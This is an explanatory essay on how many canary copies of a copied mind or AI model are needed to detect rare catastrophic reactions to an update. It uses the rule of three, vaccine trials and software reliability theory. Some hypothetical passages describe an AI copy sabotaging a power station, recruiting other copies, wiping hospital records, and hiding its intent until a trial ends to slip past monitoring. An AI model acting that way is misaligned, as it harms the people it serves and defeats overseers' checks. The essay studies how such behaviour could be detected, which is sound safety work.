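# How many canary copies of a mind are needed to detect rare catastrophic reactions, and how long they stay representative

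## Copied minds, canary copies and the statistics they need

A copied mind is a mind that exists as data on a computer, so its operator can save its complete state, duplicate it and run the duplicates side by side. Emulations of human brains would be one kind, if anyone manages to build them. AI systems are another, if they count as minds, and the statistics are the same for both. Before giving every copy a new task, idea or software update, the operator can try it on a few copies, called canaries, and withhold it from the rest if a canary reacts catastrophically. Drug trials use volunteers in a similar way, except that canaries start out identical to the copies they represent. The operator needs to know how many canaries to use and how long they stay representative of the other copies.

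### Saved states and running copies

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes in some detail a possible society of brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computing device that closely mimics the signals in a particular human brain and has that person's memories and mental habits. Copying an em means reading out its mental state as bits and loading them onto other compatible hardware. Each machine then repeatedly computes its next mental state from the last one and any new outside inputs. Right after copying, the two sequences of states would be identical if not for errors, different inputs from their surroundings, and random fluctuations in the fault-prone emulation process, any one of which is enough to make the copies diverge.

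Hanson estimates that ems could afford to store an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, and he imagines an employer who trains one em for a job and then copies it a million times. Here, the template is the saved mind state that a set of copies starts from, and it does not change. A copy is one running instance, which can then gather its own memories.

No one has such a template for a human being. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. A language model that has learned to write like somebody's diary is only a simulation by this standard. No one has emulated even a fly. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented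 a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, and within days people were posting videos of "virtual flies" playing video games. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the cells.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how well the model's behaviour corresponds to that of the original person. If an imperfect scan produced a low-fidelity emulation, it could be a poor guide to how that person would react to something. This would matter less for canaries, because they stand for other copies of the same template, which have the same flaws.

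Language models are the nearest existing case to a copied mind. Training produces a file of numbers, called the weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that running more instances then takes hardware and electricity but no more training. In April 2024 Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that every server loads the same model file, which never changes, and runs exactly the same software (reproduced in Willison 2024). The instances differ in their context, meaning the text of the conversation or task so far. They share no memory, and many exist only long enough to finish one small subtask, which *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* gives as a reason not to treat a model as if it were a person.

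It is not obvious what counts as one copy of a language model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) goes through the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considered. The model as a whole is an awkward unit because it does not change during a conversation. The physical hardware is awkward too, because one chip can handle many conversations at once and one conversation can pass between machines. Chalmers settles on the thread, which is the chain of instances that successively take over a single conversation's context. The thread also seems the sensible unit for a canary trial, because the context is where one copy's circumstances differ from another's. An operator who counted servers instead could get the size of the trial badly wrong.

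### From the coal mine to the copy

In 1895, the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed that miners use a small warm-blooded animal to detect carbon monoxide, and mines began using canaries the next year. A canary breathes fast and has a high metabolism, so the gas overcame the bird before it overcame the miners, giving them time to act.

Software engineers took over the word for a cautious way of releasing a new version, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes as standard in the industry. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a typical procedure. After passing its offline tests, the new version takes a small share of live traffic, for instance ten percent, while the old version serves the rest. If the new version's measurements hold up over a monitoring period, all traffic moves to it. If they get worse, the system automatically goes back to the old version.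 The live trial is needed because a program can do well on a curated set of test cases and still fail on the unusual ones that come from real users.

The decision is much the same for copies of a mind. After the canaries have had the exposure (the new experience, task, idea or update), the operator can give it to everyone, drop it, or try it on a larger group. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about AI agents that modify themselves, adds two requirements. The trial needs an explicit stopping condition and somebody with the authority to stop it. The candidate also must not change itself during the trial, since it would then no longer be the version that passed the earlier checks. Software can meet the second requirement, but a mind that forms memories mostly can't, because living through the trial changes it.

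The comparison with the bird also fails in a way that greatly affects how many canaries are needed. The bird was more sensitive than the miners, so very few birds could protect a whole shift. A canary copy comes from the same template as the other copies and, in the same situation, is exactly as likely to react as they are. It differs only in going first, so the trial's sensitivity must come from the number of canaries.

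There appears to be no published work on canary copies of minds, so the answer has to come from rare-event statistics, the sizing of clinical trials, software reliability theory, staged software release and recent research on rare behaviour in language models. The closest work is Carl Shulman's short paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman imagines an operator who puts thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different kinds of education, tests them, builds the next template from the best performers and deletes the others. He also suggests exhaustive psychological testing of copies, including staged situations, to find out how loyal a given saved state is. He expects that most experiments in altering the emulation itself would leave it impaired or mentally ill. Ten canaries would be enough to detect harm that common. Detection is difficult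 when an exposure benefits almost every copy but destroys one in a hundred thousand.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a person who makes a copy to try several years of meditation and takes it up only if the copy liked the results. He thinks experiments on copies could be much smaller and more definitive than today's social science, because the people being compared would no longer differ in many irrelevant ways. This is persuasive for typical effects, such as whether meditation helps, but not for rare reactions. A reaction that strikes one copy in a million will almost never appear among twenty copies, however well matched they are.

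A canary may be a person, which also gives the operator a reason to use few of them. Karnofsky warns of an enormous amount of abuse if nobody enforces informed consent. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a fictional company that rolls an emulation named Emma back to earlier, more productive states, erases her memories when she makes unwelcome choices, and extensively tests which states suit which tasks. Restoring a canary from its template after a breakdown would look much like this treatment.

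### What counts as a reaction

A reaction here means the catastrophic response that the trial is meant to detect. For example, after an update that sharpens every copy's memory, one copy might become unable to put aside an old grief and develop lasting psychosis. A copy that runs a power station might read a political argument, decide that its employer is the enemy and begin to sabotage the plant. An AI agent with new weights might meet an unfamiliar error message and wipe a hospital's records.

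The psychosis harms one copy. If such cases are scattered, their total is roughly the rate times the population. The records are different if the same error message appears in every hospital on the same morning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that when one model powers many applications, a fault in it can spread to all of them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how insurers might cover AI agents, sorts the sources of mass loss into single points of failure, correlated losses from a shared outside trigger, and systemic losses that arise when agents interact. Each has a counterpart among copies. A flaw in an update may make every copy fail, in which case the first canary reveals it. An outside trigger, such as a particular news event, may not occur until months after the trial, in which case no number of canaries would reveal it.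 The copy at the power station may also persuade other copies to commit sabotage, and a trial that keeps its canaries apart could record one saboteur but miss that the idea spreads.

### Power, confidence and independence

Suppose an operator has one billion copies of a single template and tests each new exposure on 1,000 canaries, or one copy in a million. A software team that sent ten percent of its traffic to a new version would be using the equivalent of 100 million canaries.

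The power of a trial is the probability that it detects a reaction of a given frequency, if the reaction exists, so a power figure is meaningless without the frequency. If one copy in 100 would react, 1,000 canaries will almost certainly include at least one that does. If the frequency is one in 1,000, the power is only about 63%. Trials of that size would contain one reacting copy on average, but some would contain two or three, and more than a third would contain none. At one in a million the power is about 0.1%, yet a reaction that rare would still cause about a thousand catastrophes among a billion copies.

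A clean trial, in which no canary reacts, gives an upper bound on the true reaction rate, which could still be above zero. The bound is the highest rate compatible with the result at a stated confidence, usually 95%. At any rate above the 95% bound, a trial of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of being clean. This bound depends only on the number of canaries. For 1,000 canaries it is about 0.3%, or three million copies in the operator's population. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out ten million catastrophic reactions, but not two million.

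The 95% means that if an operator used this rule in many trials, the true rate would be at or below the bound in at least 95% of them. People often misread it as a 95% probability that this particular exposure has a rate under 0.3%. To calculate that probability, the operator would also have to state how dangerous such exposures seemed before the trial.

All of these figures assume that canaries react independently. Two canaries are independent if, once the overall rate is known, learning that one reacted gives no further information about the other, as with two tosses of a coin. Copies of one mind are likely to be correlated, meaning that they tend to react the same way. In the extreme case, 1,000 canaries from one template receive identical inputs on hardware that makes no errors and adds no randomness. All 1,000 then do the same thing, and the operator learns no more than one canary would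 have shown.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation of failures near one in a fleet of agents that share a base model, and so gives the fleet's owner no credit for diversification. Agents with a common model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), so adding more of them as backups may not add reliability. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that different people had written to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This happened because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Copies have more in common than similar training, but copies that face different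 inputs should still be less than perfectly correlated. The strength of that correlation determines how many independent observations 1,000 canaries provide.

### Large enough, and of the right thing

Power calculations and upper bounds deal only with sample size. They assume that the canaries resemble the population in whatever affects the reaction, and a larger sample does not ensure this.

Suppose the operator starts all 1,000 canaries fresh from the template and tests them in a quiet virtual office, while the billion copies have spent a year in hospitals, tax offices and power stations. Each copy now has its own situation, meaning the memories, task, surroundings and inputs it has when the exposure arrives. The canaries are representative only if their mix of situations matches the population's closely enough for their reaction rate to apply to it. Divergence, the growth of differences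 between copies since they left the template, tends to reduce that match. Shulman saw a version of the problem and proposed deleting copies after a limited time, before their values could drift, but an operator who lets copies live on can't use that solution.

More canaries of the same kind do not help with this. Haldane's bird was useful because it breathed the same air as the miners. A thousand birds in an office at the surface would have stayed healthy while the miners died. If a million fresh canaries were tested and none had a catastrophic reaction, the operator's upper bound would fall to about three in a million, but it would apply only to fresh copies in a quiet office.

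## How many canaries are needed when copies react independently

Suppose an exposure would cause a catastrophic reaction in one copy in 10,000. Each canary then has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding one. If canaries react independently, the chance that all 1,000 canaries in a trial avoid one is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the trial would detect the problem only about 9.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the operator would see no catastrophic reactions, release the exposure to one billion copies, and cause about 100,000 of them.

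### The detection formula

Let p be the reaction rate and n the number of canaries. The chance that no canary reacts is (1 − p)^n, and the trial detects the reaction if at least one does, so

power = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

An operator planning a trial usually has a power in mind and wants to know n. Rearranging the formula and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − power) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole canary. Medical researchers use the same calculation. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, a trial of a combined bronchitis medicine, used it to find how many patients would give a 95% chance of seeing a reaction that affects 6% of people. The answer was 48.4 patients, which in practice means 49.

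| Reaction rate | Reactions expected among one billion copies | Power of 1,000 canaries | Canaries for 80% power | Canaries for 95% power | Canaries for 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | over 99.99% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 63% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 9.5% | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,609,438 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

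Raising the power from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more canaries, but detecting a reaction that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

The formula does not include the size of the population, so an operator with 50 million copies would need the same 29,956 canaries to look for a 1-in-10,000 reaction as an operator with a billion. Population size does affect which rates the operator can tolerate. A rate of one in a million means about 50 catastrophes among 50 million copies and 1,000 among a billion.

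At the extreme, the operator might want a 95% chance of finding a reaction that would strike just one of the billion copies. The formula gives three billion canaries, more than the number of copies that exist, because it assumes an unlimited supply. With only a billion copies, the operator would have to test 950 million of them, leaving just 50 million to protect.

### The rule of three

After a clean trial the operator knows n and wants to know which reaction rates are still plausible. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a trial of that size would come out clean exactly 5% of the time:

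(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and the upper bound is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They suggested using it for samples above 30, but even for a sample of 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. The bound of three million copies for 1,000 clean canaries comes from this rule, and the exact figure is about 2.99 million.

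The 3 in 3/n applies at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound for any confidence level as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error, such as 0.05. For large n, this is about 2.3/n at 90% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. The paper uses the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can permanently damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients. Because this harm is so common, seven patients can be enough to show that a protective treatment reduces it. If all seven take cisplatin with the treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the combination's rate is below 31%.

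### Reactions that nobody notices

The detection formula assumes that the operator notices every reaction. If the operator notices only a fraction s, each canary's chance of producing a noticed reaction falls from p to ps. The number of canaries needed for 95% power therefore rises from about 3/p to about 3/(ps), and the upper bound on p after a trial with no noticed reactions rises from 3/n to 3/(ns).

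If the operator notices half of all reactions, detecting a 1-in-10,000 reaction takes about 60,000 canaries. If the operator notices only a tenth, it takes about 300,000. At that lower detection rate, testing 1,000 canaries with no noticed reactions puts an upper bound of 3% on the reaction rate, or 30 million copies out of a billion.

The figure of a tenth has a precedent in drug safety. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety analysts, includes a check in which analysts multiply the number of observed cases by up to ten to allow for cases that doctors and patients may not have reported. An operator who watches canaries closely should detect a larger share of reactions than a system that waits for reports. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, cite evidence that researchers find substantially more adverse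 effects when they actively look for them or work through a checklist.

Some reactions would still be hard to detect. A canary that has become psychotic will probably show it sooner or later, but one that has decided to sabotage its employer has a reason to behave normally until the trial is over. For such a reaction, s could be close to zero, and then no practical number of canaries is enough. A clean trial wouldn't reveal this problem, because a harmless exposure and a poor detection method both lead to zero recorded reactions.

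Unexposed control copies would not solve the problem either. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of a drug study whose doctors apply inconsistent criteria for liver damage. If the doctors make the same errors in treated and untreated patients, the difference between the groups tends to look smaller than it is.

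### How many people medicine uses

The first human trials of a new vaccine or drug can be tiny. For an HIV vaccine trial reported in *A Phase I Double Blind, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized Study…*, Keefer, Gilmour and colleagues (2012) divided 56 healthy adults into four dosage groups, each with ten people on the vaccine and four on placebo. They calculated that if none of the ten had a serious reaction, the upper limit on the rate would still be 30.8%. The formula used here gives 26%. Their limit is higher because they used a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% error at the upper end. Either way, a group of ten provides very little evidence of safety. A vaccine that seriously harmed one person in four would leave all ten unharmed about one time in 18.

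*Safety and immunogenicity of BK-SE36/CpG malaria vaccine in healthy Burkinabe adults and children* (Ouédraogo, Bougouma and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that planned to vaccinate at least 29 people in each of three age groups. A group of 29 gave a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious event if the true risk was 10%, and a 77% chance if it was 5%. All 87 people together gave a 58% chance if the risk was 1%. The researchers vaccinated adults first, then children aged five to ten, then toddlers, and reviewed the safety data before each step down in age. Small numbers make sense because the first people to receive something new run the greatest risk, and a few dozen are enough to reveal a common harm. An operator could begin with ten or twenty canaries for the same reason, as long as nobody takes the result as evidence about rare reactions.

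By the time a drug company applies for approval, it has usually tested many more people. The main international standard for drugs taken for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a joint guideline for Europe, Japan and the United States that the agency still lists as current. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people in total are expected to take the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for at least a year.

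If none of the 1,500 had a reaction, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at one in 500, equivalent to two million copies in the operator's population. The trial would have a 78% chance of detecting a reaction that affects one person in 1,000, but only a 14% chance of detecting one that affects one in 10,000. Under the guideline, regulators do not expect developers to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000 before approval. Japan accepted as few as 500 people in some cases because it also required companies to keep monitoring for harm after the drug went on sale.

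The guideline calls for more people in some cases, such as when similar drugs have caused a specific serious harm, or when the benefit is small or reaches only a fraction of those treated. An operator could reasonably apply the same exceptions to copies. An update that makes every copy slightly more cheerful should be tested on more copies than one that repairs a dangerous fault.

### The rotavirus vaccines

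Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. RotaShield, the first vaccine against it in the United States, came into use in August 1998. It turned out to cause some cases of intussusception, a rare obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into the next.

There had been a hint of this earlier. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, five of 10,054 infants given one of several candidate rotavirus vaccines in 27 trials developed the obstruction, compared with one of 4,633 given a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant. About 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before licensing. If it harmed one infant in 10,000, a group of that size had only a 50% chance of including even one case that the vaccine caused, and doctors would still have had to tell that case from the obstructions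 that infants get anyway.

By July 1999, a voluntary reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after roughly 1.5 million doses of rotavirus vaccine. In *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, CDC compared this with the 14 to 16 cases expected by chance in the week after a dose, so the reports alone showed no clear excess. But CDC knew that doctors reported only some cases, and early data from California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, although neither study was large enough to be conclusive. CDC therefore recommended postponing further doses while larger investigations went ahead. Those investigations led to an estimate of one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

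Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) explains that most new vaccines are tested for safety in about 5,000 to 10,000 people before licensing. For RotaTeq, Merck planned to enroll at least 60,000 infants and could add groups of 10,000, up to 100,000 in total. It enrolled about 70,000 at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. The manufacturer of Rotarix, a third vaccine, ran a trial of similar size.

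| Trials | Infants given vaccine | Infants given placebo | Bowel obstructions, vaccine v placebo | Chance of at least one vaccine-caused case if the vaccine harms 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 early trials of several vaccines | 10,054 | 4,633 | 5 v 1 | 63% |
| RotaTeq | 34,035 | 34,003 | 6 v 5 within 42 days of a dose | 97% |
| Rotarix | 31,673 | 31,552 | 6 v 7 within 31 days of a dose | 96% |

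The RotaTeq counts come from *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006), and the Rotarix group sizes come from *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006). Only the vaccinated infants correspond to canaries, so a trial of more than 60,000 infants has a little over 30,000 canaries. That is close to the 29,956 that the detection formula gives for a 1-in-10,000 reaction at 95% power. Merck's statisticians calculated their figure differently because they had to compare the vaccine and placebo groups, not just wait for a first case.

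The trials' reassuring results did not show that the risk was zero. Vesikari and colleagues estimated RotaTeq's relative risk at 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4. For Rotarix, the interval ran from about three fewer to about two extra cases per 10,000 infants, so its upper end was as high as the estimated risk from RotaShield. After both vaccines went on sale, studies in several countries found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. At those rates, the 34,035 infants given RotaTeq in the trial would have had 0.3 to two extra cases on average, too few to detect among the ordinary cases.

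At the same rates, a billion copies would suffer 10,000 to 60,000 catastrophes. Each of the two larger trials vaccinated more than 30 times as many infants as the operator has canaries.

### What the formula takes for granted

The figures above depend on three assumptions, one of which is that canaries react independently. If copies tend to react alike, the canary counts in the first table are too low.

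The formula also uses a single fixed rate, though some copies may be much more vulnerable than others. This is fine if the operator picks canaries at random from the whole population, because p is then the average rate. But if the canaries come mostly from a less vulnerable group, the trial can badly underestimate the risk. In the HIV vaccine trial, five of the ten people on the highest dose had severe symptoms such as fever, chills or muscle pain, compared with one of the 30 on lower doses. Testing only the lower doses would have given a badly misleading picture of the highest one. The formula also requires the rate to stay the same between the trial and the release.

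Finally, the reaction has to appear while somebody is watching. Most RotaShield cases came within a week of a dose. The RotaTeq researchers counted cases for 42 days because the new vaccine might act more slowly, contacting families on days 7, 14 and 42. They lost track of fewer than one infant in 1,000, which matters when the result depends on about a dozen cases. The international drug guideline recommends that 100 people take a drug for at least a year because, although most adverse effects first appear within a few months, some may take more than half a year. Even if the other 1,400 people were all fine for a few weeks, those 100 can only show that the rate of harm within the year is at most 3%.

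If an update that sharpens memory leads to psychosis only after eight months of dwelling on an old grief, a thousand canary copies watched for a day will all look healthy. Adding more canaries would not help, but running them on faster hardware might, if the delay depends on how much a copy has experienced rather than on outside events.

### Why "no reactions seen" sounds like "no risk"

Eypasch and colleagues wrote their paper because surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They collected well-known reports in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Using the rule of three, they calculated upper bounds on the risk that ranged from four in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. One of the reports had already called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix.

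Zero looks like a natural summary of a clean trial because it is the rate that fits the result best. The usual textbook formula for a margin of error adds to the problem. It multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate, so when nobody reacted, the margin of error is also zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that such approximate methods do not work when there are no adverse events, and that researchers then commonly report no interval, so readers see only "0 of 40".

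*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example of how little it can mean to observe no reactions. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk.

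Repeated success can mislead in the same way. Suppose an operator tests 100 different updates on 1,000 canaries each, and every update would cause a catastrophic reaction in one copy in 10,000. About 90 of the trials would be clean. The operator would probably come to trust the procedure, even though each of those 90 updates would go on to harm about 100,000 copies.

People can also read too much danger into a clean trial. Three million reactions is the upper bound after 1,000 canaries were fine, not the expected number. Winkler and colleagues argue for combining the result with prior knowledge. If radiologists expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%, then after 167 patients had no reaction they could be 95% sure that it was below 0.11%. Other reasonable starting beliefs with the same expected risk raise that figure to as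 much as 0.4%. An operator who had already released fifty similar updates to the whole population, and counted the reactions, could start from that record. The first update of its kind has no such record, so 3/n may be the best figure available.

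## What a trial without failures says about the next, larger stage

After 1,000 canaries show no reaction to an exposure, the operator has to decide how many copies receive it next. The upper bound on the reaction rate is 3/n, but the decision also depends on how likely the next group is to have no reactions, and how many it could have otherwise. Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control airliners. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, and nobody can test a system for that long.

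### The chance that the next stage is clean

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what an observer can conclude from a program that has run for some time, t₀, without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate. To represent someone with no prior knowledge, they treated all possible rates as equally plausible before the test. The probability that the program then runs for a further time t without failing is

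t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. It would have to run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

An operator counts copies instead of hours, but the reasoning is the same. Before the trial, let every reaction rate p between 0 and 1 be equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A rate of p leaves n canaries clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so a clean trial makes high rates much less plausible than low ones. For any given rate, the chance that the next m copies are all clean is (1 − p)^m. Averaging this over the revised plausibilities gives

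(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 clean canaries, another 1,000 copies have a 50% chance of all being clean. If the operator instead expands to 10,000 copies in total, the chance that the 9,000 new ones are all clean is 10%. If the operator expands to a billion, the chance that all the new ones are clean is about one in a million. To be 99% sure that a billion further copies will all be clean, the operator would need about 99 billion clean canaries.

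These chances are so low because a reaction can be rare enough not to occur in any of the canaries and still common enough to appear in a bigger group. If the rate is one in 2,000, for instance, there is a 61% chance that none of 1,000 canaries will react, but a 99% chance that at least one of the next 9,000 copies will.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One such system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Running 10,000 of them side by side would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten. They concluded that experiments could not establish reliability at this level.

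Copies of a mind are easier to multiply. All one billion copies would supply 10 billion hours of experience in ten hours, but this would leave no unexposed copies to protect. A thousand canaries would need about 1,140 years to supply the same experience, though the operator could shorten this with faster hardware or extra canaries made only for the trial. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after 20 years and accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They added that other doubts then become more important, such as whether testers can trust the test equipment and the method used to decide what counts as a failure. For canaries, the equivalent doubt is whether the operator would recognise a reaction.

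### What growing in stages achieves

An operator who doubles the number of exposed copies after every clean stage gets from 1,000 to about a billion in 20 steps. With the uniform prior, the chance that all 20 steps are clean is about one in a million, the same as if everyone were exposed at once. The chances for the individual steps are 1,001/2,001, then 2,001/4,001 and so on, and when they are multiplied, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Going in stages limits how many copies have had the exposure when the first reaction appears, but it does not make the exposure any safer.

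After n copies without a reaction, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the expected number of reactions among the next m copies is at most about 3m/n. That bound is 3 if the next stage doubles the total number of copies (m = n) and 27 if it increases the total tenfold (m = 9n). Going from 500 million copies to a billion therefore has the same bound as going from 1,000 to 2,000, because the bound on the rate falls in proportion as the number of added copies grows.

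This works only if copies react independently and the operator sees the results of each step before starting the next. The bound applies to the average number of reactions, so the actual number can be higher. With the uniform prior, there is a 97% chance that a doubling causes four reactions or fewer, and a 95% chance that a tenfold step causes 28 or fewer.

The last column of this table is again for an exposure that harms one copy in 10,000. It includes any reactions among the canaries and assumes that the operator stops permanently after the first step with a reaction.

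| Growth per step | Steps from 1,000 copies to a billion | Chance that the next step is clean (uniform prior) | 95% bound on expected reactions in the next step | Average total reactions if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 91% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Doubling | 20 | 50% | 3 | 1.4 |
| Tenfold | 6 | 10% | 27 | 4.2 |
| Everyone at once | 1 | 0.0001% | 3 million | 90,000 |

Because the canaries usually miss this reaction, releasing the exposure to everyone at once harms 90,000 copies on average. Doubling the number of exposed copies at each step reduces that to between one and two. Doubling gives much the same result for any reaction that is rare enough for the canaries to miss but common enough to appear well before the last step. The operator discovers a rarer reaction later, but after about the same number of copies have suffered. Steps smaller than a doubling prevent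 little further harm, since the operator needs to see at least one reaction to have a reason to stop.

Growing in stages is slow because each stage has to last as long as a reaction takes to appear. If reactions appear within a day, 20 doublings take 20 days. If they appear only after eight months, as with the memory update that leads to psychosis, 20 doublings take more than 13 years, and even six tenfold steps take four years. Automating the ramp-up, as software teams often do, doesn't shorten the time a reaction takes to develop. An operator who moves on early should count as clean only the copies that are at least eight months past the update, which can make n much smaller than the number of copies exposed.

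### When one reaction is already too many

A limit on the number of reactions limits the total loss only if each reaction does limited damage. The memory update meets this condition. If three more copies developed psychosis, it would be terrible for them, but the operator could then stop the rollout.

A single copy that sabotages a power station and persuades others to join it could do damage that depends little on the size of the stage, so an expected number of three or fewer reactions is not reassuring. In such a case the operator needs to know the chance of having no reactions at all. With the uniform prior, this chance is 50% for every doubling, however many doublings have already passed without a reaction. Even the canary trial may be too dangerous if a canary can reach the power station's controls.

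Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, make a similar distinction for driverless vehicles. A public authority, or a manufacturer who fears that one early accident would put off buyers, may want high confidence that a vehicle will cause no accidents. If the main concern is paying compensation after each accident, the number of accidents matters more than whether there are any at all.

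Littlewood and Strigini note that even the aviation standard of one failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That risk is far lower than an even chance of failure at every doubling, but an operator needs evidence from outside the trial to reach it.

### Evidence from before the trial

The uniform prior is a poor description of what most operators believe. It implies that, before the trial, they expected half of all copies to react. Someone who has written an update that only changes how copies file their receipts may have good reason to think it cannot cause psychosis in any of them. If that is right, the reaction rate is exactly zero, and no copy will react however many receive the update.

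Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, built a theory of aircraft software certification on this possibility. In terms of copies, let P₀ be the probability that the template is wholly free of the reaction, and let p be the reaction rate if it is not. The chance that m copies are all clean is

P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − p)^m.

The second part shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the total never falls below P₀. An operator with good reason to be 99% sure that the template is free of the reaction can be at least 99% sure that a billion copies will be clean. Without that reason, the same confidence required 99 billion clean canaries.

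There is still a 1% chance that the template is not free of the reaction, in which case p could be very high. Rushby and colleagues expect certifiers and the public to want some assurance in that case too. Canaries can provide it for copies, as test flights do for aircraft. But the calculation then needs a probability for every possible value of p. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can provide these probabilities. Weather forecasters and bookmakers learn to judge probabilities well because they make predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right, but an expert on critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

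Strigini and Povyakalo therefore looked for the most pessimistic answer compatible with P₀ alone. They proved that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single reaction rate, q. If q were very high, the clean trial would practically have ruled it out, and if it were very low, it would hardly matter in the next stage. The worst value lies in between. After n clean canaries, the chance that the next m copies are clean is at least

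[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^n],

using whichever q makes the result smallest. For 1,000 canaries, a doubling and a P₀ of 90%, that is a rate of about one in 1,400.

If P₀ is 50%, a doubling has at least an 83% chance of being clean, and a tenfold expansion at least 60%. If P₀ is 90%, these minimums rise to 97% and 93%. They hold for trials of any size, because for rare reactions only the ratio of m to n matters. For a jump from 1,000 canaries to a billion copies with a P₀ of 90%, the minimum is 90%, so the clean trial has added practically nothing.

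### Confidence bootstrapping

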